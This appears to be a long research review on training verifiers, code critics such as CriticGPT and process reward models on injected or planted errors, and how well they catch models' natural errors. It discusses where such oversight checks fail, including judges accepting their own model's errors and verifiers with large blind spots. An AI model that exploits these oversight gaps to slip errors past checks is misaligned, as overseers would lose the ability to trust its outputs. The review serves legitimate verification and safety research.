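Without random sampling, as in the main test, a model responds to the same text in the same way, whoever wrote it. If the injector reproduces a natural error exactly, at the same step of the same solution, the model will flag both or neither. The drop in recognition must therefore come from differences in which errors occur at which steps, and how often. Coverage doesn't measure most of this, because the test placed the injector at the step where the model had gone wrong, while training placed it at random steps.

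Qwen's clean version got 92% of the multiplications right. If each of the seven steps is equally likely to fail and any failure spoils the answer, about 1.2% of its steps are wrong. Training included some 100,000 injected errors, so by this rough estimate only about 1,200 of them would have fallen on steps that Qwen would have got wrong anyway.

Placement can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama's clean version got only 2% of the multiplications right, so by the same calculation more than 40% of its steps were wrong. Random injection must often have hit steps that are hard for Llama, yet its recognition of natural errors collapsed too. Wu and colleagues also tried more complex ways of choosing the steps but saw no improvement.

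At least three explanations remain, and they could all be partly true:

- **Context.** The model learned to spot errors in ordinary places but had too little practice in the places where it tends to fail.
- **Shared blind spots.** The error-trained version started from the same weights as the clean version that made the errors, so it probably finds the same wrong steps likely.
- **Difficulty.** Natural errors may be hard for any judge of similar ability.

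Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. One is to train an unrelated model of similar ability on the same injected errors and test it on the same natural ones. If it recognised many more of the natural errors than the original model did, shared blind spots would be the likely cause. The other is to inject errors only at steps where the clean version fails. This training should improve recognition of natural errors if context is the problem, but if difficulty is the problem, the model should struggle even with the injected errors.

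### A judge related to the writer

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how models judge their own errors and those of other models, though it used prompted models and not verifiers trained on injected errors. Six models answered questions about medical images, and then each judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. For a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors, that would mean accepting 78% to 93% of its own.

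Hiding the answer from the judge didn't remove the problem. When a model tried a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. But question difficulty may still explain some of the effect, because a model's own errors always fall on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors may fall on questions it can answer.

The pattern also appears in text, including Sudoku. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much accuracy improves if a system samples answers until a verifier accepts one. Verifiers from a different model family than the solver helped most, and models checking themselves helped least. The benefit generally shrank as the solver and verifier became more alike.

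Shared blind spots also limit what repeated checking can achieve. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the mathematics for a system that returns an answer only if $k$ checks all accept it. As in the earlier limit on best-of-n, $p$ is the share of correct answers to begin with and the checks never reject a correct one, but $\alpha$ is now the probability that one check accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of correct answers among those that pass is

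$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

The average is over the wrong answers that the generator actually produces. Suppose half the answers are correct and a check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If every wrong answer had the same 30% chance of being accepted, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be correct. If some wrong answers are much more convincing than others, so that two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, that figure falls to 95.3%, because wrong answers that pass the early checks tend to pass the later ones too. Han concludes that developers have to estimate $\alpha$ from the generator's own errors, since a verifier can do very well on synthetic errors and still have a large blind spot. The supporting experiments use simulated data, not real verifiers.

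Where an error appears can also affect a judge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed 14 open models the same error either in the user's message or in their own unfinished answer. The models were on average 64.5% less likely, in relative terms, to reach the correct result when the error was in their own answer. This can't explain the drop that Wu and colleagues found, because both kinds of error in their study appeared in the model's own text. But it suggests that a separate verifier would do somewhat better than a model interrupting itself, even with the same weights.

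The improvement may be small for natural errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These were probably among the harder cases, since the models had already failed to correct them once, and the mistakes they still didn't catch may be beyond their knowledge.

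### Errors that are hard to check

*Variation in Verification* (2025) supports the difficulty explanation. It had 15 models judge answers from 15 models, and wrong answers from strong models were harder to reject. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through a coherent solution. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) treats shared failures and a gap in ability as separate causes of missed errors, and notes that even a verifier with unrelated weaknesses catches fewer of a strong model's subtle errors.

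How hard an error is to detect can't be judged from the task alone. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that small models could compute a sum and still accept a wrong one. It tested four models on short word problems with a mistake in the solution. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, classified about 60% of cases correctly when the mistake appeared in only the equation or only the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." When the wrong number appeared in both, its accuracy dropped to 12%, although it always computed the sum correctly when asked.

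Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to parts of the network that check whether two numbers in the text match. This check happens in the middle layers, before the later layers finish computing the correct sum. When the researchers copied information from a late layer back to an early one, the model became much better at spotting the repeated error. This fits a guess by Wu and colleagues that their models learned separate mechanisms for computing a step and for checking it. So a model can miss an error even when it has computed the right answer, and training that connects the two mechanisms might help more than injecting errors that more closely match the model's own.

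### Training on the model's own errors

If context is the main problem, training on a model's real failures should work better than training on injected ones. The evidence so far is mixed, and it is about models that correct themselves rather than verifiers.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) also used 4×4 Sudoku, with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. An exact checker marked the model's own failed attempts, and the researchers trained the model to return to the last position from which it could still solve the puzzle. It solved 17 percentage points more of the mixed-difficulty puzzles and 18 more of the hardest ones than a model trained on correct solutions alone. These gains are larger than the ten points from injected errors, but the model was different and had help from a program that deleted the failed attempt from its text.

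For harder mathematics, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut failed solutions in half and had the same model continue the first half until it reached the right answer. They trained models to produce these continuations. On seven tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than after training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. The researchers didn't check whether the first halves contained mistakes, so some of the training may have taught the model nothing about recovering from errors.

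Other results are negative. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that training a model on verified corrections of its own errors made it better at predicting corrections for new problems. But when continuing from an error, it reached the right answer less often than after the standard training that the corrections had replaced. The test used only 20 to 25 questions per model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on synthetic examples of a model starting off-topic, admitting it and recovering. It then tried to correct itself more often but succeeded no more often, at least while the researchers were altering its internal activations.

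A verifier only has to notice an error, but these studies mostly measure whether a model reaches the right answer, which also requires fixing the error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four open models mainly to not noticing errors. Even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

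### A verifier tested on increasingly unfamiliar errors

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, come closest to varying how well injected errors match a model's own for a verifier whose judgement counts separately. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software projects and to write tests that reject wrong fixes. They rewarded tests for failing on broken versions of a fix, made by rules or by another model, and on the model's own wrong fixes from other attempts at the same problem.

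They then ran the tests on a fixed set of wrong fixes for problems the model had not trained on. The table shows the share the tests rejected before training, after supervised training on successful bug-fixing attempts, and after the reinforcement learning with broken fixes.

| Source of the wrong fixes | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
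| Rules used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Rules not used in training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| A language model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Natural attempts by other models | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over fully to natural errors, adding 12 points there and 11 on each kind of artificial error. In the last column, rejection is still lower on natural errors (74%) than on familiar ones (91%), but the gap was larger for the untrained model (51% and 72%). Since the gap existed before the model had seen any injected errors, it seems to come mainly from natural errors being harder to detect.

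This result is more favourable than a test of injected errors alone would be, for two reasons. The training included the model's own wrong fixes, which are natural errors, so the result can't be attributed to the broken fixes alone. The tests also run the code, which gives them evidence that a model reading a solution lacks. The exact rejection rate is uncertain, because Mohsin and colleagues report elsewhere that the tests rejected 87% of wrong fixes in a collection they also describe as natural, and they don't explain the difference from 74%.

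## What happened when people inserted bugs to train a code critic?

Mohsin and colleagues used rules and models to insert bugs into code. Two years earlier, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, mostly on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. They tested it on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors.

### Planting and describing the bugs

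The contractors worked on Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. They edited an answer to introduce a bug, then wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in a code review. They could also run an existing critic on the edited code, and were instructed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three tries. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the critics and the research team. They updated the critic twice during data collection, so much of the data was meant to get past ChatGPT and much of it past an early CriticGPT.

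The rule keeps a bug only if the critic misses it at least once in three tries, so it mainly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. A critic that finds a bug with probability $q$ on each try will miss it at least once in three tries with probability $1-q^3$. A bug that it finds 80% of the time would pass the check about half the time, and one that it finds 95% of the time would pass about one time in seven. The rule also selects for difficulty but not realism, since a bug that is hard to find may not be one that ChatGPT would write.

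After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and then gave it an overall rating. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than other people did. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

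### Why a known bug helps the raters

Critiques are easier to check when the code has a known bug. Without one, a critique's style can sway raters. McAleese and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better. They agreed much more often when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it. The question they agreed on most was whether a critique mentioned the bug.

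This seems to have mattered a great deal for training. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a worse reward model. However, GPT-4 judged the critics in this experiment, and people never evaluated them. The large majority of the training comparisons also came from edited code, so critics trained without it may have had less data as well as noisier data. The result shows that the planted bugs were useful, but not whether the benefit came mainly from the bugs themselves or from the reference descriptions that came with them.

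In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a critic without planted bugs or human ratings. They reward it when a second model, which stays fixed, uses the critic's feedback to correct the code. This requires an automatic way to tell whether the corrected code works.

### Planted bugs and bugs from normal use

McAleese and colleagues built two test sets. One held planted bugs kept out of training. The other held ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low during ordinary rating and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem. The bugs in this second set were natural errors, but only ones that a person had already noticed. They were less severe on average than the planted bugs and easier for people to catch.

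On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The natural bugs were easier, so people wrote more complete critiques of them, which left the critic less room to do better. Its smaller lead over people on this set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it performed worse.

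CriticGPT also raised far more nitpicks and reported far more nonexistent bugs than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they made fewer false claims than the model alone and wrote more complete critiques than people working alone.

These results are for the full system, which added a search to the trained critic. The search makes the critic quote a passage from the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. This gives $4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$ candidate critiques. The system picks the critique with the highest sum of reward score and a bonus for each passage it comments on. With a larger bonus, the system catches more bugs but also makes more false complaints.

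Without the search, the critic trained by reinforcement learning did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. A critic that rarely sees a certain error in training gains little by mentioning it and risks a lower rating for nitpicking. Similarly, the classifiers described earlier, which were trained on minimally edited texts, learn to discount the features that editors leave alone.

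The comparison with ChatGPT is not quite fair, because the production version was trained with much more data and computing power. The critic without the search had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. So training on planted bugs made the critic better at finding natural errors overall, but also made it neglect some types.

In the first of two further experiments on other kinds of natural errors, the critic reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem and a second contractor saw both the answer and the critique, the second contractor gave a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly low ratings in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so it doesn't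 measure how many errors the critic missed, but it does show that the critic could find natural errors far from its training data.

In the second experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, without running the code. Reading the critic's comments did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such problems, and they suspect that a single critique could not match that effort. The errors in these solutions are natural ones at the limit of what the model can do, and training on bugs planted in ordinary answers probably does little to prepare a critic for them.

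McAleese and colleagues call the mismatch between planted and natural bugs a key issue with their approach. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, lists a related limitation. The work covered errors that a critic can point out in one place, but real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

### Could the critic have recognised the edits?

McAleese and colleagues tested whether the inserted bugs were trivial to detect by training classifiers to predict whether a program had been tampered with. Small models did poorly on a test with equal numbers of edited and original programs, and larger models did steadily better.

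The small models' failure is evidence that the contractors didn't consistently leave obvious signs of their edits, such as odd formatting or unusual variable names, because a small model could have learned to spot those. The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because they may have become better at finding bugs or at detecting faint traces of editing, and a classifier's single probability doesn't show which. The researchers also trained the classifiers on good and bad code from many other sources to make them as strong as possible, so the classifiers didn't learn from the contractors' edits alone.

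Critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. A critic only gets credit if its critique describes the bug, so it can't succeed just by detecting that someone edited the code. In these cases, the critics found errors in code the classifier had rated as untouched, so they weren't relying only on the cues the classifier used.

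That doesn't show how critics found the bugs in the other 90% of cases. A critic could have noticed an unusual line and then worked out what was wrong with it. Such a critic would do worse on natural errors, which have no editing traces. The classifier may also have been weak, since its scores did not predict the critics' success very well. The test also doesn't show whether the critic practised on the right types of bug. The evidence for that problem is stronger, because the critic trained without the search neglected error types that contractors seldom planted.

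### Training models to insert bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which they thought would plausibly make the faulty code more like the assistant's usual output. Several groups have since built such models, but mostly to train code-repair models rather than critics. A repair model is told that the code contains a bug and usually gets failing tests, but a critic often has neither kind of information.

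Prompting is the easiest way to get a model to insert bugs, but it gives poor results. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in one existing collection of faulty programs, GPT-4 had written comments such as "Here is the bug" and given a variable the value "bug introduction". The study instead fine-tuned a model on correct and incorrect versions of programs that people had submitted to coding problems. The model writes only the lines to change.

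Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used reinforcement learning to train one 32-billion-parameter model in two roles. In one role it breaks a software project, and in the other it repairs the damage. If a share $s$ of the repair attempts succeeds, the bug earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\end{cases}$$

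and a bug that fails basic checks earns −1. A bug that one attempt in eight repairs earns 0.78, while one that half the attempts repair earns only 0.1. The reward therefore favours bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

Simply asking the model for a bug produced trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The model learned more when it was told to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements to the project. Wei and colleagues also made new exercises from the model's failed repairs, which contain natural errors it made while trying to fix planted bugs. The trained model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and it did better than a model trained with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Rewarding the model just for producing a valid bug worked almost as well as using the carefully shaped reward.

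A bug can be too hard to be useful for training, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and learns nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that four attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model all failed on 47 of 63 generated tasks and all succeeded on 3. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The researchers used the stronger model's successes as lessons and rewarded the bug inserter for tasks that proved useful in training. The repairer's score on a harder set of real issues rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% when the model trained only against itself.

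### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

Tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not that anyone would make the change by mistake. This limitation mattered in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to insert and to repair bugs. The model kept getting better at repairing bugs from a fixed version of the inserter, but its performance on realistic bugs improved early in training and later declined, most of all on bugs that involved people.

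To counter the drift, Choi and colleagues gave the inserter an extra reward for edits that resembled a reference set of 900 bugs, and they sometimes had the repairer practise on the reference bugs. Each measure alone raised the average repair rate by less than two percentage points, but together they raised it from 29.1% to 36.1%.

The test used faulty code from four sources for the same 127 programming tasks. For the first, people planted bugs in correct programs, as OpenAI's contractors had done. For the second, people edited a model's failed attempt. The other two were natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the share of bugs repaired, depending on which bugs were in the reference set.

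| Reference bugs | Planted by people | Model errors edited by people | Qwen's natural errors | gpt-oss's natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| From people only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| From models only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Steering the inserter towards human bugs helped by 3.8 points on bugs people had planted and 6.3 points on model errors people had edited, but did little for models' natural errors. The two natural-error columns changed by four tasks in one direction and two in the other. McAleese and colleagues saw the same weakness in their critic, but here only the source of the bugs varied. The gains from the full set are also easier to achieve than they would be in practice, because its bugs came from the same four sources as the test.

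Stronger models also had much more trouble repairing natural errors than planted ones. Without seeing any test results, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the human-planted bugs, but only 19.7% of Qwen's errors and 17.3% of gpt-oss's. When it saw the results of failed tests, its repair rate stayed the same for planted bugs but rose to 44.9% for Qwen's errors and 50.4% for gpt-oss's. A likely reason is that a planted bug sits in a program that is otherwise right, so the rest of the code shows what the program should do. A model's failed attempt may rest on a misunderstanding of the task, in which case the surrounding code is misleading too.

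### Bugs made by accident

An agent can also produce bugs without trying to. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared this with deliberate insertion by having Claude Sonnet 4 work on 128 open-source Python projects. In one condition, the researchers told it to insert a subtle bug. In the other, they told it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed. If none failed, the agent kept changing the code until one did.

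The next table compares the resulting bugs with the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. The first three rows show how often each model fixed them.

| | Real issues | Requested bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Length of the change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |

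Accidental bugs were harder to fix than requested ones for the two stronger models, Claude and GPT-5, but easier for GPT-4o. Claude's success rate fell by about as much as GPT-5's even though Claude had made the accidental bugs itself, so there is no sign here that a model has special trouble repairing its own mistakes.

Sonwane and colleagues argue that accidental bugs are more natural, mainly because their mix of types resembles that of human-written changes. The requested bugs were mostly of two types, errors in tracking a program's state and unintended changes to shared data. But the instructions had suggested such bugs, with examples that included shared lists and modified global variables, so a different prompt might have produced a different mix. The requested bugs were much closer in size to the real issues. An accidental bug came with about ten times as much changed code, roughly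 half of it documentation.

Not every accidental bug is a mistake. In one example, the agent added a new module to a library, and a test failed because it compared the library's modules with a fixed list. In another, the agent improved the colour contrast of a display style, and a test failed because the stored values were out of date. A model trained to repair code can learn something by making these tests pass, but a critic trained on such examples would learn to flag correct code.

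Accidental bugs had a small advantage for training. Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 successful repairs from existing datasets, then tested the effect of adding 1,200 more. Adding repairs of requested bugs left its SWE-bench Verified score unchanged at 49.9%, while adding repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%, or about ten more issues solved out of 500. Adding the same number of repairs from the existing datasets gave 50.5% to 50.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, adding repairs of accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

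### Do reviewers catch accidental bugs as often?

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether critics notice bugs, which repair rates don't measure, in code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models without special training reviewed two buggy versions of modules from the same 42 designs. One version had a natural mistake that a language model made while writing the module, and the other was a correct module in which a program had changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator looks out of place, while a language model's natural bug sits in code written to look right. The injected bugs were cruder than those OpenAI's contractors inserted, so the gap could be smaller for carefully planted bugs.

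The study also supports giving a critic credit only when it names the bug. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained the problem in only 41% of them. Across all 114 pairs of buggy and correct modules, though, 94% of the reviewers' correct "buggy" verdicts came with the right explanation.

The gap between synthetic and real bugs is much larger in ordinary software. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that models reviewing code changes had an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic bugs typically covered five lines, followed familiar patterns and came one at a time. F1 also falls when bugs are rarer, so part of the drop may be due to a different share of faulty changes.

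OpenAI moved on from CriticGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers write that the earlier methods were not suitable for deployment. Their newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code, and it aims for few false alarms even if that means missing some bugs. They tested it on issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code, so the test, like CriticGPT's natural test set, leaves out bugs nobody noticed.

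The reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. In everyday use the difference was smaller. Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written by Codex alone. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one, so these rates measure how useful people found the comments more than how many bugs the reviewer caught.

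## Do process reward models trained on corrupted steps find errors in natural solutions?

A program can be checked by running it, but a worked solution in mathematics or logic usually has to be judged by reading it. A PRM does this one step at a time, which makes injecting errors more complicated. For a preference pair, it is enough to know that the edited answer is worse than the original, but training a PRM requires a label for every step, including all the steps after the error.

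### What happens to the steps after the error

Suppose a correct solution finds that x = 3 and then that x² = 9, and an injector changes the first result to x = 2. The injector can do three things with the next step.

| Treatment of the next step | Text | Does it follow from x = 2? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | x² = 9 | No | Yes |
| Recompute it | x² = 4 | Yes | No |
| Delete it | none | – | – |

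As in the pens example, leaving the step after an injected error unchanged creates an inconsistency that reveals the error, and recomputing that step removes the inconsistency. But the recomputed step is hard to label, because it applies sound algebra to a wrong number. Deleting everything after the error avoids the labeling problem, but if the correct solutions in the training data run to the end and the wrong ones stop at their mistake, the PRM can learn to distrust solutions that stop early.

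Many researchers settle the labels by looking for the first-error step. Let $P_t$ be everything established before step $t$, that is, the facts in the question and the conclusions of the earlier steps. Step $s_t$ is valid if its conclusion follows from $P_t$. The first-error step is the earliest invalid one,

$$k = \min\{t : s_t \text{ does not follow from } P_t\},$$

and the labels are $y_t = 1$ for every step before $k$ and $y_t = 0$ for step $k$ and all steps after it. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), which trains a verifier on feedback from a compiler for formal mathematics, credits this rule to Uesato and colleagues.

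The first-error step $k$ need not contain a false statement. For example, the solver may guess a true result without the facts to support it. No false statement can appear before step $k$, because sound steps from true facts lead only to true statements.

Under this rule, a 0 on a late step means only that the solution has already gone wrong. The step x² = 4 gets a 0 because the earlier step x = 2 is wrong. Another rule labels each step by whether it follows from the steps before it, even if those are false, so x² = 4 gets a 1. Both rules give the same labels up to and including the first error.

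### Injecting errors into chains of logic

Chi and Wang build their training data from logic puzzles because a program can check whether one statement in a puzzle follows from others. They start with a conclusion and work backwards through a set of rule templates to find facts that would support it. A symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions by formal rules, confirms each step. This produces a correct chain in which each step has facts, a rule and a conclusion.

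They then pick a step to corrupt, and the rule used at that step determines which errors are possible. In one example, the rule is that a character named London either grew up near the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. London did not grow up near the coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The injected error replaces "exactly one" with "both or neither", which leads to the conclusion that London did not learn to navigate by sound.

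Next, the program checks that the new step is wrong. For most error types, it discards the example if the corrupted conclusion could be derived from the facts and steps before it. Some erroneous steps have true conclusions. For example, a chain may use a fact that it could have derived but hasn't yet. For these, the program instead checks that the step breaks the required order or uses a rule in the wrong direction.

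The prover then recomputes all later steps as if the corrupted conclusion were true. Finally, a language model translates both chains into prose, using the same background story and the same wording for each fact, so that they differ in reasoning but not in subject.

Recomputing the later steps leaves no telltale break, and sometimes those steps have the same facts, rules and conclusions in the corrupted chain as in the correct one. In an example about a baker called Monkey Buns, the corrupted chain skips a step that establishes a needed fact, but its last two steps otherwise match those of the correct chain. Those two steps count as wrong only because of the missing step, so a PRM can't label them correctly without reading the earlier steps.

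The translation could still leave an injection signature. For a correct step, the prompt asks for a brief reason why the conclusion fits. Wrong steps get an extra rewrite that removes words such as "mistake", "unsupported", "assumes" and "relies". This keeps the text from directly revealing the label, but the absence of these words, or of a reason, could itself become a clue.

The mix of errors is also very different from the errors language models make in mathematics. In 54% of the 20,000 training examples, the error is confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one of". In another 6%, the chain repeats an earlier step, which counts as an error because it adds nothing. Language models often repeat steps harmlessly in their solutions, so a PRM trained on these examples might reject steps that a human marker would accept.

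### Choosing among a model's own answers

Chi and Wang first tested their PRMs with best-of-8 on seven sets of reasoning questions, most of them about logic. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote eight solutions to every question, and a PRM based on the same model picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The wrong solutions were therefore natural, but the test measures only whether the PRM picked a right answer, not whether it found the mistakes in the others.

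| Scorer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without PRM training | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best PRM trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| PRM trained on injected logic errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |

For Qwen, the lead over the best existing PRM is half a percentage point. The Qwen comparison models specialised in mathematics, so this small lead on logic questions may come from training on logic rather than from the way the errors were made. For Llama, the average rose from 0.528 to 0.545 with 5,000 training examples and to 0.591 with 20,000. More injected data therefore helped, but there was no comparison with the same amount of logic data containing natural errors.

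Another baseline is a majority vote, which picks the most common of the eight answers and needs no training. Qwen's PRM beat it, scoring 0.615 against 0.540. The published figures for Llama are inconsistent. The reported average for majority voting is 0.574, but its scores on the seven tasks average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the PRM. On one task, majority voting also scores higher than an oracle that succeeds whenever any of the eight answers is right, which is impossible. One of the Llama entries is probably a mistake, so it isn't clear whether the PRM helped Llama more than voting did.

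### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Researchers mostly use ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) to test whether PRMs find errors in natural solutions. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. The math problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or declared every step correct. Three of them had to agree. If they didn't, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts, then discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. The discarded solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so those left in the benchmark may be somewhat easier than those in real use.

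A PRM has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. One common method is to go through the steps in order and take the first one that the PRM scores below 0.5. Let $a_{\text{err}}$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{ok}}$ the share of correct solutions that it passes without complaint. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}.$$

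This score differs from the F1 scores mentioned earlier, which combine precision and recall. A PRM that approves everything or objects to everything gets 0. A PRM that finds 20% of the errors and passes 97% of the correct solutions gets 33, because the lower figure affects the score more.

The benchmark also shows that it is unsafe to infer correct steps from a correct final answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. RISE and similar methods treat every step of such a solution as correct before they inject an error. That is nearly true for grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH about half of these solutions would already contain a natural error labeled as correct.

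### From logic puzzles to natural mathematics

On ProcessBench, Chi and Wang's Llama model had an average F1 score of 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 injected examples and 19.2 after training on 20,000. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among the steps and the verdict "all correct" would score about 13, judging by the average length of the solutions. The model therefore did worse than guessing before training and after 5,000 examples, and only modestly better after 20,000.

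The untrained model's score is a weak baseline, since a model that accepts or rejects almost everything scores near 0 regardless of its ability to check reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give a mixture of verdicts. Still, this training included no mathematics, so the PRM's score of 19.2 suggests that some ability to check reasoning carried over.

A model of this size can learn much more than that. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, trained a version of the same Llama model on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 46.9. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise finds that step annotations remain particularly important on ProcessBench. In its comparison, a PRM with additional large-scale step labels scored best, and one trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1.

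The gap between 19.2 and 46.9 can't be attributed to injection alone, because the subject differs too. PRM800K contains natural errors in mathematics, whereas the injected errors come from puzzles about truth values.

### Judging steps and finding the first error

Chi and Wang also tested five general models on 100 of the solutions they had injected with errors, each seven to ten steps long. They measured how often a model judged a step correctly and how often it found the first error. The last column of the table shows how often a model would find the first error if it judged every step independently with its overall accuracy $a$. To find a first error at step $k$, a model must accept $k-1$ steps and reject the next, which happens with probability $a^k$. The column averages this probability over eight equally likely positions.

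| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found | Expected from step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 11% |

Finding the first error is harder than judging steps, and Chi and Wang conclude that it is a separate ability. But for the two best models, the gap is about what one would expect from occasional misjudged steps adding up over a long solution. Only Kimi did clearly worse than its step accuracy would suggest.

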